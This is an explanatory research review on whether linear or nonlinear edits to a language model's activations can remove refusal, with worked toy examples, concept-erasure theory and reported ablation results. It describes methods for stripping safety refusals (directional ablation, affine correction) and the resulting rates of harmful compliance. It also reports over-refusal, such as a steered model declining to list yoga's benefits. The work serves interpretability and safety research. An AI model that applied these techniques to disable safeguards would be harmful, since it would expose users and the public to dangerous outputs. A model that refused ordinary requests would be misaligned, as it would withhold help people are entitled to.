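# Can a linear intervention remove refusal from a language model, or is nonlinear concept removal needed?

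## What refusal is inside a model, and what removing it could mean

A conversational language model refuses when it declines a request. Developers train models to do this through fine-tuning, which comes after the model has learned from large amounts of text. They use examples of good answers, or comparisons between better and worse answers, to teach the model to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. The training is imperfect, so models still answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones (over-refusal).

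Researchers have looked for refusal in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that removing one direction from the activations stops a range of chat models from refusing. Later studies have disputed how far that result holds, partly because of differing evidence and partly because writers use "linear" and "remove" to mean different things.

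### Activations as points in space

A language model works on tokens, the pieces into which it splits its text. A token may be a whole word or a fragment: the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), their account of a tool for looking inside models. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network, the multilayer perceptron, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to what is already there:

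new activation = old activation + attention output + perceptron output

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again. It generates a refusal one token at a time, like any other reply. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that researchers can edit activations because each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, so a change at one layer carries forward to every later layer.

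An activation with two numbers would be a point on a sheet of paper. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the geometry is the same. Researchers can study these points without changing them, for example by training a probe, a classifier that reads some property from activations. They can also change the points and watch the output. According to Lincroft and colleagues, observing activations shows what a model represents, while intervening on them shows what it uses. Even a probe that detects refusal perfectly does not prove that the model relies on what the probe has found.

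### Directions, and two ways to edit along them

Researchers usually find a direction by taking the difference in means. They run the model on two sets of prompts, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose a toy model has two-dimensional activations that average (5, 6) on harmful prompts and (2, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8). This is a candidate refusal direction, meaning that moving the activations along it may make the model more or less likely to refuse.

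Now take one harmful prompt with activation x = (6, 3). Its component along r is the dot product r·x, found by multiplying matching entries and adding: 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6. Directional ablation subtracts that component:

x' = x − (r·x)r = (6, 3) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, −1.8)

The new point has a component of zero along r, and whatever lay at right angles to r is untouched. Activation addition instead adds a fixed multiple a of the direction:

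x' = x + ar

Setting a = −5 moves the same point to (3, −1) and lowers its component from 6 to 1. Setting a = +5 moves a harmless prompt at y = (3, 1) to (6, 5) and raises its component from 2.6 to 7.6, about the level of the harmful prompts.

Addition shifts every point equally, so x and y are still 3.4 apart along r after the edit, and a probe could still tell them apart. Ablation removes this difference by setting both to zero along r, but it doesn't change their components at right angles to r, where x and y still differ in this example.

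What a difference in means measures depends on the two sets being compared. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless instructions, which differ in content as well as in how the model responds. *ALTSTEER* (2026) compares harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered, so the harmful content largely cancels out. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, used Arditi's contrast for safety refusals, but for refusal in general they paired each harmless question with a refusing reply and a helpful one. All of the resulting directions can be called a "refusal direction", though Arditi and colleagues concede that theirs might stand for "harm" or "danger".

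### Why anyone expects a direction

The expectation comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which in its best-known form is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Early support came from models that represent single words, where the vector from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is so loose that hardly anything could refute it, and neither version settles whether refusal is a direction.

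Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a given model, place in the model, feature and dataset. One of their examples is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations could tell "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy, but black pieces from white with only 62–75%. The black-and-white result had looked like evidence of a nonlinear representation until the researchers tried the other labels. A study that fails to find a linear representation of refusal may also have used the wrong labels.

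### Four meanings of "linear"

The narrowest meaning is one direction. The edit is the ablation above, and the claim is that a single r is enough.

A wider meaning is a subspace, the set of points reachable by combining several directions. If r₁ to r_k are unit vectors at right angles to one another, ablation subtracts all their components at once:

x' = x − (r₁·x)r₁ − … − (r_k·x)r_k

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found concept cones for refusal with up to five dimensions. A concept cone is a set of directions that each control the same behaviour, and any combination of them with non-negative weights is also in the set. This finding is evidence against a unique refusal direction, but not against linear removal, because a linear map can remove five directions as well as one.

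A linear edit can remove a concept even if the model represents it along a curve. For example, a circle lies in a plane, and ablating the two directions that span the plane collapses the circle to a point. This also removes everything else the model represents in that plane.

The third meaning is an affine map, a linear map followed by a constant shift. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that ordinary ablation treats zero as the natural value for "no refusal", and nothing guarantees that it is. In the toy model the average harmless activation (2, 2) has a component of 2.8 along r, so ablation pushes even harmless prompts somewhere they do not normally go. The affine correction removes the component and puts back the typical harmless amount:

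x' = x − (r·x)r + (r·m)r, where m is the average harmless activation

For x this gives (4.08, 0.44), with a component of 2.8. The correction can matter a good deal. In one non-transformer model, Marshall and colleagues got gibberish from plain ablation and coherent text from the affine version. Activation addition is technically affine too, since it is a pure shift. The erasure method LEACE is also affine, but uses a more elaborate matrix.

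The last category contains every map that no fixed matrix and shift can reproduce. An example is "ablate r, but only where the component exceeds 4", which moves x to (2.4, −1.8) and leaves y at (3, 1). An affine map always sends the midpoint of two points to the midpoint of their images. This rule sends the midpoint of x and y, (4.5, 2), to (1.92, −1.44), but the midpoint of the two images is (2.7, −0.4), so the rule is not affine. An edit that is applied to some prompts and not others is therefore nonlinear as a whole, even if it is linear in each case.

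| Edit | Harmful prompt x | Component along r | Harmless prompt y | Component along r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 3) | 6 | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Addition, a = −5 | (3, −1) | 1 | (0, −3) | −2.4 |
| Ablation | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |
| Affine correction | (4.08, 0.44) | 2.8 | (3.12, 1.16) | 2.8 |
| Ablation above a threshold of 4 | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 | (3, 1) | 2.6 |

In all four cases, "linear" or "nonlinear" describes the edit to the activation. The layers after the edit are nonlinear, so even a linear edit can have very uneven effects on what the model writes.

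### Three things one might remove

"Removing refusal" can mean removing the information that a request is harmful, removing the decision to refuse, or removing the wording of a refusal.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that a model's information about whether a request is harmful is separate from its decision to refuse. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole input, which includes a few formatting tokens after the instruction. Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful one. At the end of the input, they grouped by whether the model refused.

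Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The normal answer for a harmless request is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The first result is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction represents something other than a tendency to refuse. The second is weaker evidence that the directions differ, because a model pushed towards declining would also be expected to answer "No". Zhao and colleagues found better evidence in models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, whose internal harmfulness signal stayed largely unchanged.

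Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar split in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. The cosine between the direction that marks harm and the change in activations that accompanies a refusal never exceeded 0.10 in size at any layer, where 1 means the two point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Adding the harm direction as the model generated its reply restored many missing refusals, but the direction that best described refusals at the output did not reliably produce them. This result comes from a single model that reasons at length before it answers, but it is a reason not to assume that the direction that best describes a behaviour also controls it.

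The wording of a reply doesn't reliably show whether the model refused. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classified the replies of 16 models to 200 harmful prompts. They judged compliance by whether the model did the task, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer, or the reverse. In OpenAI and Anthropic models, the share of refusals containing an apology fell from more than 90% in early 2024 to 0–4% by early 2026, which is a problem for experiments that detect refusals by stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues used a list of such phrases, including "I'm sorry", but added a second score for whether the reply was unsafe, since a reply without an apology may still be a refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering can affect style too, with different refusal directions producing different types of refusal.

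What counts as success depends on which part of refusal an edit targets. Erasing the model's information about harm might well stop refusals, but the model could then no longer assess whether a request was dangerous, a serious loss when a user asks for that assessment. Removing only the decision to refuse would preserve that ability. Removing only the refusal wording might leave a model that politely changes the subject and still does not help.

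### The question in testable form

Marshall and colleagues left for future work the question of whether linear methods can fully erase concepts like refusal or whether nonlinear ones are required. In terms of behaviour, the question is whether any linear or affine intervention stops refusal across prompts and kinds of refusal while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

The question is whether any linear intervention can remove refusal, so one successful edit would be enough to answer yes. Answering no is harder because it requires ruling out every subspace and every affine map. The failure of a single direction, or of one method for estimating it, is far from enough to justify a no.

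Models refuse harmful requests, but they also refuse when they lack the knowledge to answer or when instructed to refuse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examines knowledge-based refusals alongside safety refusals. An edit could work on one kind of refusal and fail on the others.

Without the last condition, the question would be trivial, because multiplying every activation by zero is a linear map that stops all refusals, along with everything else the model does. Wang and colleagues exclude the crudest edits of this kind by counting an ablation as a success only when the model no longer refuses and its reply is still coherent. But a model can write coherently and still have lost accuracy or the ability to recognise danger. Such off-target damage, meaning any unintended change in behaviour, also counts against the edit.

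## What the theory of concept erasure guarantees

Researchers developed concept erasure mainly to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender or race, for example in decisions about hiring or loans. An eraser changes activations so that probes can no longer predict the attribute from them, and the theory describes which probes will fail. It doesn't cover whether a model will still refuse requests. Inferring that from the failure of probes takes extra assumptions, and much of the disagreement about linear removal comes from leaving them out.

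### Removing one probe at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, defined success relative to a family of probes. Activations guard a concept against a family if no probe in it predicts the concept better than always guessing the most common class. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), aims to defeat the family of linear probes:

1. Train a linear probe, which scores each activation x by w·x plus a constant.
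2. Project every activation onto the nullspace of w, the set of points where w·x = 0. For a two-class concept this is directional ablation along w, and it leaves the probe giving every activation the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations, and repeat until no new probe beats the guess.

INLP runs in rounds because a second direction may still partly separate the classes after the first is removed. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that each new probe is at right angles to the earlier ones and that all the projections combine into a single projection. INLP is therefore a linear map, however many rounds it runs. Each round removes one dimension when the concept has two classes.

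INLP was tested on word vectors for the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words, along with some neutral ones. A linear classifier separated the two genders perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, so a lot of the gender information remained in a form that linear classifiers could not use.

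INLP's thirty-five rounds were also more than linear guarding required. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) achieved similar guarding with one projection along the difference in means. INLP had some further effects on measures of bias, but most appeared after linear guarding was complete, and random projections produced much the same effects. The number of rounds INLP runs is therefore a poor estimate of how many dimensions a concept occupies.

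### LEACE and the theorem about means

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that explains why one projection can be enough. Activations linearly guard a concept, meaning that no linear probe can predict it with a lower average loss than a constant guess, exactly when every class has the same mean activation. The theorem requires the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions, to be convex, meaning that the penalty for an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Cross-entropy, a loss commonly used to train probes, is convex.

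Half of the proof follows from the convexity of the loss. Within any class, a probe's average loss is at least the loss it would have if it gave every example the class's average score. Because the probe is linear, that average score is the score of the class's mean activation. If the classes have the same mean activation, they have the same average score, and the probe can do no better than one that gives every example that score.

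For the other half, suppose that no linear probe beats the best constant guess. Start from that guess, where the weights w are all zero. No small change to w can lower the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to w must be zero. For two classes with means m₀ and m₁, and a share p of the data in class 1, the slope of the cross-entropy loss at this point is

p(1 − p)(m₀ − m₁)

Since both classes have members, this is zero only if m₀ = m₁.

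An affine edit therefore linearly guards a two-class concept exactly when its matrix sends the difference in means, δ = m₁ − m₀, to zero. Directional ablation along δ does this, so it has the full linear guarantee for the prompts, layer and token position used to measure the means. Activation addition shifts every point equally, so it leaves δ unchanged and lacks this guarantee. *MidSteer* (2026) proves the related result that the standard steering set-up for erasing a concept is a special case of LEACE.

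LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine eraser that achieves linear guardedness with the smallest average squared change to the activations. For two classes its formula is

x' = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where m is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. (When Σ has no inverse, a generalised inverse takes its place.) Like ablation, LEACE moves each point along δ. The difference is in how far.

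Suppose the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each coordinate has variance 2 overall, and the covariance between them is 1. Ablation sets the first coordinate to zero, an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with half the second coordinate, which is its best linear estimate from the second coordinate, and the average squared change is 1.5. Both edits make the class means equal, but LEACE also preserves the covariance between the coordinates that the rest of the network was trained with.

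When researchers use erasure to measure how much a model relies on a concept, the choice of eraser can greatly change the result. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information, which has 18 classes, from the language model BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left some linear information behind, while LEACE removed only 17. They then erased the same information from every layer of several larger models, going from first to last because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, LEACE raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. SAL, an older eraser that does not adjust for correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24. Removing random subspaces of the same size had no visible effect. A researcher who used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model relied on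 parts of speech, and the same mistake is possible with refusal.

LEACE changes activations the least only among affine maps. EleutherAI, the research group behind it, later derived the edit that changes them the least when the new activation can be any function of the old one. So a nonlinear edit may disturb the activations less, even when the guarantee is purely linear.

In another post, EleutherAI gave a reason to use the difference in means, δ, even when the labels are slightly wrong. Suppose a researcher labels prompts by harmfulness, but the model uses a related concept, which a linear score β·x tracks. If that score, with suitable scaling, predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess, then β·δ must be positive. Otherwise harmful prompts would score no higher on average than harmless ones, and a constant would do just as well. Adding δ to an activation therefore always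 raises the score, and δ has the best worst-case effect of any direction of the same length. This may help explain why activation addition works with a direction that might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. However, the argument assumes that the model's concept is linear, and it doesn't show whether the score will rise enough to change a reply.

### Limits of the linear guarantee

He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that LEACE guarantees equal class means only on the data used to fit it. A fully trained linear probe scores at chance on that data by construction, so its score there is not evidence about new prompts.

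Means that are equal overall can also be unequal within groups. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noted that a probe might fail to predict gender across a whole set of biographies but still predict it among the nurses. He and colleagues later proved that when an attribute to be erased is correlated with one to be kept, no edit can remove the linear information about the first both overall and within each group without also destroying the linear information about the second.

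Harmfulness and refusal are correlated in just this way. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and sees equal numbers of each. An ideal edit might remove the decision to refuse and keep the information about harm, so that the average activation is h₁ for harmful requests and h₀ for harmless ones, whether or not the model used to refuse them. But 90% of the requests it used to refuse are harmful, against 10% of those it used to answer. The means of these two groups therefore differ by

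(0.9h₁ + 0.1h₀) − (0.1h₁ + 0.9h₀) = 0.8(h₁ − h₀)

A linear probe can still use information about harm to predict which requests the model used to refuse. Preventing this requires either making h₁ equal h₀, which removes the linear information about harm, or introducing new differences within each group that cancel the difference between h₁ and h₀. A probe that can still predict the old refusals is therefore weak evidence that an edit has failed.

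He and colleagues tested their result on four vision models and 85 pairs of facial attributes. After LEACE, the erased attribute was still readable within groups in all four models, and the gap between the overall and within-group tests grew with the correlation. The numbers may differ for refusal, but the proof does not depend on the kind of model.

### Equal means, readable class

Linear guardedness can hold while the class remains perfectly readable. Suppose a two-dimensional activation takes four equally likely values, with the classes at opposite corners of a square:

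- class A: (1, 1) and (−1, −1)
- class B: (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

Both classes have mean (0, 0), so there is no difference in means for LEACE to remove, and it returns every point unchanged. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, would learn weights of zero. The product of the two coordinates still separates the classes, since it is 1 for class A and −1 for class B.

A neural network can use this without multiplying, because one nonlinear layer with two units is enough. One unit computes x₁ + x₂, the other computes −(x₁ + x₂), and each replaces negative values with zero. The two outputs sum to 2 for class A and 0 for class B. If this layer controlled refusal, the model could refuse every request in class A and none in class B, even after perfect linear erasure.

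The square also shows why the choice of loss matters. The rule "class A if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1" applies a cut-off to a linear function, and it classifies three of the four points correctly. This does not contradict the LEACE theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. The activation is therefore linearly guarded under the definition in *LEACE* but not under the earlier one in *Null It Out*, which is based on accuracy.

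In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) used a similar arrangement to show that a model's linear output layer can recover linearly erased information, contrary to a common argument. With four options, the layer can give each quadrant its own highest-scoring option, and the quadrant reveals the class. They proved that a version of the common argument holds for outputs with two options, under some assumptions, but a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so that proof does not apply.

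In this example, a linear edit can still remove all information about the class. Setting the second coordinate to zero leaves both classes with the same two points, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), in equal proportions, so no probe can tell them apart. "Linear" can describe the edit or the probes that fail after it, and a linear edit can sometimes make nonlinear probes fail too. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) train an orthogonal projection, which is linear, to make the classes' whole distributions indistinguishable, not only their means.

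### Matching covariances as well as means

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extended the LEACE theorem to polynomial probes, which can use squares and products of coordinates. Quadratic probes fail exactly when the classes have the same means and covariances. Probes of degree N fail exactly when the averages of all products of up to N coordinates are the same for every class. In the square, the covariance between the coordinates is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, so the product of the coordinates reveals the class.

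Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, derived the least-change edit that gives one class the mean and covariance of another. If only the means have to match, the best edit is a simple shift by the difference in means, which gives a formal justification for activation addition when researchers apply it to one class only. Matching the covariances as well requires a matrix. In one dimension the edit is

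x' = m' + (s'/s)(x − m)

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the class being moved, and m' and s' are those of the target class.

Suppose class A takes the values 1 and −1, and class B takes 2 and −2, all equally often. The means are equal, so LEACE again does nothing. Halving every value in class B makes the classes identical. But this requires knowing which points belong to class B, because halving the values in both classes would leave them just as easy to tell apart. The map applied to each class is affine, but the rule as a whole is nonlinear in the sense defined earlier. Singh and colleagues had to estimate the class from the activation, using a small neural network in one experiment and the nearer class mean in another.

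Matching covariances clearly helped in their tests. They trained classifiers to predict a person's profession from a short biography and measured how unevenly the classifiers treated men and women. With activations from Llama-2-7B, the gap fell from 0.143 to 0.133 after LEACE and to 0.085 after covariance matching, with almost no loss of accuracy. For GPT-2 Large, the share of completions rated toxic fell from 25% to 16% after mean matching and to 9% after covariance matching. These experiments used older models and tested gender bias and toxicity, not refusal, but they suggest that matching means alone can miss something that affects behaviour.

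An edit that uses the class label can also write information about the label into the result, because the label determines which map each point receives. Quirke and Belrose saw this when they equalised the means and covariances of image classes and then trained new networks on the edited images. Two modern architectures learned slowly for about 16 passes through the data, then improved suddenly and ended with a lower error than on the original images. Applying one map to all the images avoids this problem, but the version they tried left some of the quadratic information in place. They concluded that the known methods of quadratic erasure are unreliable.

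Two classes can still be perfectly distinguishable when their covariances match as well as their means. Suppose class B instead takes the value 0 half of the time, and √2 and −√2 a quarter of the time each. It now has the same mean and variance as class A, so every quadratic probe fails, but the two classes have no value in common.

### Full independence

However many statistics an edit matches between the classes, a more flexible probe may still recover the class. Nonlinear guardedness rules this out by requiring the edited activation to be statistically independent of the class. The distribution of activations is then identical in both classes, and so is the distribution of anything that later layers compute from them alone. For this guarantee to cover a language model's reply, all the activations that feed into the reply would have to be jointly independent of the class, since attention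 can bring in the same information from other token positions.

Independence is hard to achieve and verify. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* that an edit trained to defeat one kind of nonlinear probe did not protect against other kinds. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that defeating every nonlinear probe without destroying other information is intractable unless we know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a network could store the information in encrypted form, where no practical probe would find it.

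In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) worked out what an ideal nonlinear eraser would look like. They assume that a fixed rule generates each activation X from the concept C and from U, which is everything else worth keeping, and that different combinations of U and C always give different activations. An encoder turns X into an erased version Z, and a decoder estimates X from Z and the concept label.

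Their main theorem concerns the case in which Z is independent of C and the decoder rebuilds X perfectly. Z then meets their definition of perfect nonlinear guardedness: it contains no information about the concept, and no other encoding that is independent of the concept retains more information about X. The proof rests on one identity, which holds whenever Z is independent of C:

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

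The left side is the amount of information that Z holds about X. H(X | C) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the concept is known, and H(X | Z, C) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known too. Perfect reconstruction makes H(X | Z, C) zero, so Z holds as much information as possible. Because U is independent of C, this amount equals all the information in U.

The theorem assumes that Z and C are independent and shows that nothing else has been lost, but it does not show how to achieve independence. Simai and colleagues train the encoder and decoder to reduce reconstruction error plus a penalty for dependence between Z and C. They say the guarantee describes representations that meet the ideal conditions, which training on finite data may not achieve. They state the theorem for discrete variables but also give a bound for imperfect reconstruction that applies to ordinary numerical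 activations.

Both small examples above fit the theorem. For the square, let Z be the first coordinate, with c = 1 for class A and c = −1 for class B. The decoder returns (Z, cZ), which is always the original point. For the classes at ±1 and ±2, let Z be the sign of x. The decoder multiplies Z by 1 or 2, depending on the class. In both examples, Z is independent of the class and keeps all other information about the point.

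A language model can't use Z directly, because its later layers need an ordinary activation as input. The decoder can produce one if we give it the same label for every input. With c = 1 throughout, the edit for the square is the linear map (x₁, x₂) → (x₁, x₁), which removes the class completely by moving every point into class A. For ±1 and ±2, the edit replaces x with its sign, which is nonlinear. No affine map could do the same job, because an affine map on a single number is either reversible, which preserves the class, or constant, which erases everything. So there are concepts that only a nonlinear edit can remove without destroying everything else. Whether refusal is one of them depends on how models represent it, which we can't determine from the theory alone.

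The assumption that U is independent of C is the one most likely to fail for refusal. If C is whether a request is harmful, U would have to include the request's topic, and harmful requests are more common on some topics than on others. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when a concept is entangled with information worth keeping, no method can erase the concept and fully preserve that information. They simulated this problem with a four-class concept and three hidden quantities, making one quantity increasingly dependent on the concept. Their nonlinear probe stayed near chance throughout, and the other two quantities remained almost perfectly readable, but information about the dependent quantity gradually faded as the dependence grew. An eraser trained on harmfulness might similarly remove some of a model's information about a request's topic, and measuring only refusals would not detect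 that loss.

### Ending refusal without erasing the class

Erasing information about a class can leave a model's behaviour intact, as the square showed. An edit can also end a behaviour while leaving the class easy to predict from the activations. In the toy model, harmful prompts have an average activation of (5, 6) and harmless ones (2, 2). Suppose the model refuses whenever w·x exceeds 3, where w = (1, 0), so that only the first coordinate affects refusal. The affine correction along w sets w·x to 2, the harmless average, for every prompt, so the model never refuses. But the second coordinate is unchanged and still averages 6 for harmful prompts and 2 for harmless ones, so a linear probe can easily use it to predict the class.

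LEACE instead moves both class means to the overall mean, which is (3.5, 4) if there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Edit | Average harmful prompt | Average harmless prompt | Refused at the average? | Can a linear probe predict the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 6) | (2, 2) | Harmful only | Yes |
| Fix w·x at 2 | (2, 6) | (2, 2) | Neither | Yes |
| LEACE | (3.5, 4) | (3.5, 4) | Both | No |

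After LEACE, the average prompt of either class is above the refusal threshold. Some individual prompts would fall below it, but the edit has made the model treat the two classes more alike without making it stop refusing. Singh and colleagues similarly point out that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might well produce more toxic text. Full independence wouldn't help, because it only guarantees the same refusal rate for both classes, and that rate could be 100%.

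Erasing linear information is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for ending a behaviour. Nothing after the edit in the toy model can rebuild the refusal decision, but later layers in a real model might rebuild it from whatever information the second coordinate still holds. If they do, removing more of that information would make the edit more robust. Researchers can find out whether this happens only by running the edited model and reading its replies.

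## Experiments on a single refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues edited the activations of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, to see whether the models would still refuse. They had first looked for a refusal circuit, the attention heads and neurons that together produce a refusal, but found only a rough outline of one. In a post that previewed their paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), they proposed that many kinds of harmful prompt produce one shared feature, and that the model refuses when this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

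### The tests for necessity and sufficiency

For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at every layer and at each formatting token after the instruction, and treated each difference as a candidate direction. Using a smaller set of prompts, they chose the candidate whose ablation most reduced signs of refusal, among those that pushed the model towards refusing harmless prompts when added and left its output on harmless prompts almost unchanged when ablated. They excluded candidates from layers close to the output, where ablation might only block the words that open a refusal, such as "I cannot".

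In the ablation test, the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token position to see whether it is necessary for refusal. They gave the models 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten categories of harm. The unedited models refused nearly all of them. With the direction removed, refusal rates fell sharply and the models gave unsafe replies.

To test whether the direction is sufficient to cause refusal, the researchers added the difference in means at one layer while giving the models 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse them. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. It made a false claim about harm as well as refusing, which fits the concern that the direction represents "danger" rather than refusal itself.

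Both tests used new prompts, so the result isn't an artefact of the prompts used to pick the direction. But the selection step had already looked for a direction that would pass. The experiment therefore shows that each model has at least one direction that passes, but gives little evidence of how well a typical difference in means would do. Arditi and colleagues call the paper "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to find the direction.

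### Results by model

Arditi and colleagues also reported results for six of the models on 159 harmful requests from another test set, HarmBench. A classifier judged whether the model had carried out each request. They ran this evaluation with and without the default system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
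|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models but a very large difference to the Llama-2 models. The wording of their default prompts doesn't explain this gap. Llama-2's prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant, but giving Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen 7B lowered its score only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Across 12 system prompts, the edited Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while the edited Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

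An edit that works on requests alone can fail when a developer adds instructions. Some of these failures may not be refusals, since the classifier would also give a low score to a vague or useless answer. Still, the Llama-2 results are hard to reconcile with the claim that every refusal in these models depends on the ablated direction.

Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to later models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found no consistent trend in how well refusal resists removal.

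### The benchmark that suffered

On most standard benchmarks, the edited models did about as well as the originals. The average drop was below 1%, although Qwen 7B fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. All 13 models scored lower on it, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points.

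TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unedited Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version answered that there was no definitive proof, then suggested reasons why a government might hide the truth. The edit hadn't obviously removed any knowledge, but it had made the model more likely to go along with the question. Perhaps the direction also controls a wider tendency to push back against the user. If so, the lower TruthfulQA scores come from the same change that stops refusals, and a cleaner estimate of the direction might not avoid them.

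Arditi and colleagues also compared ablation with subtracting the difference in means, which is activation addition in reverse. The two edits stopped refusals about equally well, but in all 13 models, subtraction did more than ablation to worsen the model's predictions of replies that the unedited model had written to harmless prompts. For Gemma 2B, the prediction error rose from 0.254 to 0.311 after ablation and to 0.853 after subtraction. As in the toy model from the first section, subtraction pushes activations on harmless prompts far below their usual range.

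### Control without one-dimensional representation

Passing both tests is good evidence that one direction can control refusal. The preview post went further and said there was "strong evidence" that models represent refusal in one dimension. It relied on plots in which the activations for harmful and harmless prompts separated along the single axis on which they varied most. But the models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and hardly any of the harmless ones, so the separation could reflect a representation of harm rather than refusal.

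The two tests also can't show that refusal is represented in one dimension, because a direction can pass both even when refusal depends on two coordinates. Suppose activations have two coordinates, which average (5, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones, and the model refuses only when both exceed 2.5. The difference in means is (4, 4). Ablating this direction makes the coordinates sum to zero, so they can't both exceed 2.5 and the model never refuses. Adding (4, 4) to the average activations on harmless prompts moves them to (5, 5), where the model refuses.

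But the component along this direction doesn't determine whether the model refuses. A prompt at (8, 1) has a component of 6.4 and gets an answer, while a prompt at (3, 3) has a component of 4.2 and gets a refusal. To predict refusal, we need both coordinates and a nonlinear rule for combining them, even though a linear edit along one direction is enough to stop every refusal.

The direction in this example isn't unique. Any direction with two positive entries passes both tests if the added vector is long enough. Real models also seem to have more than one such direction. Wang and colleagues found several distinct directions with comparable control over safety refusals, and a concept cone contains a family of them.

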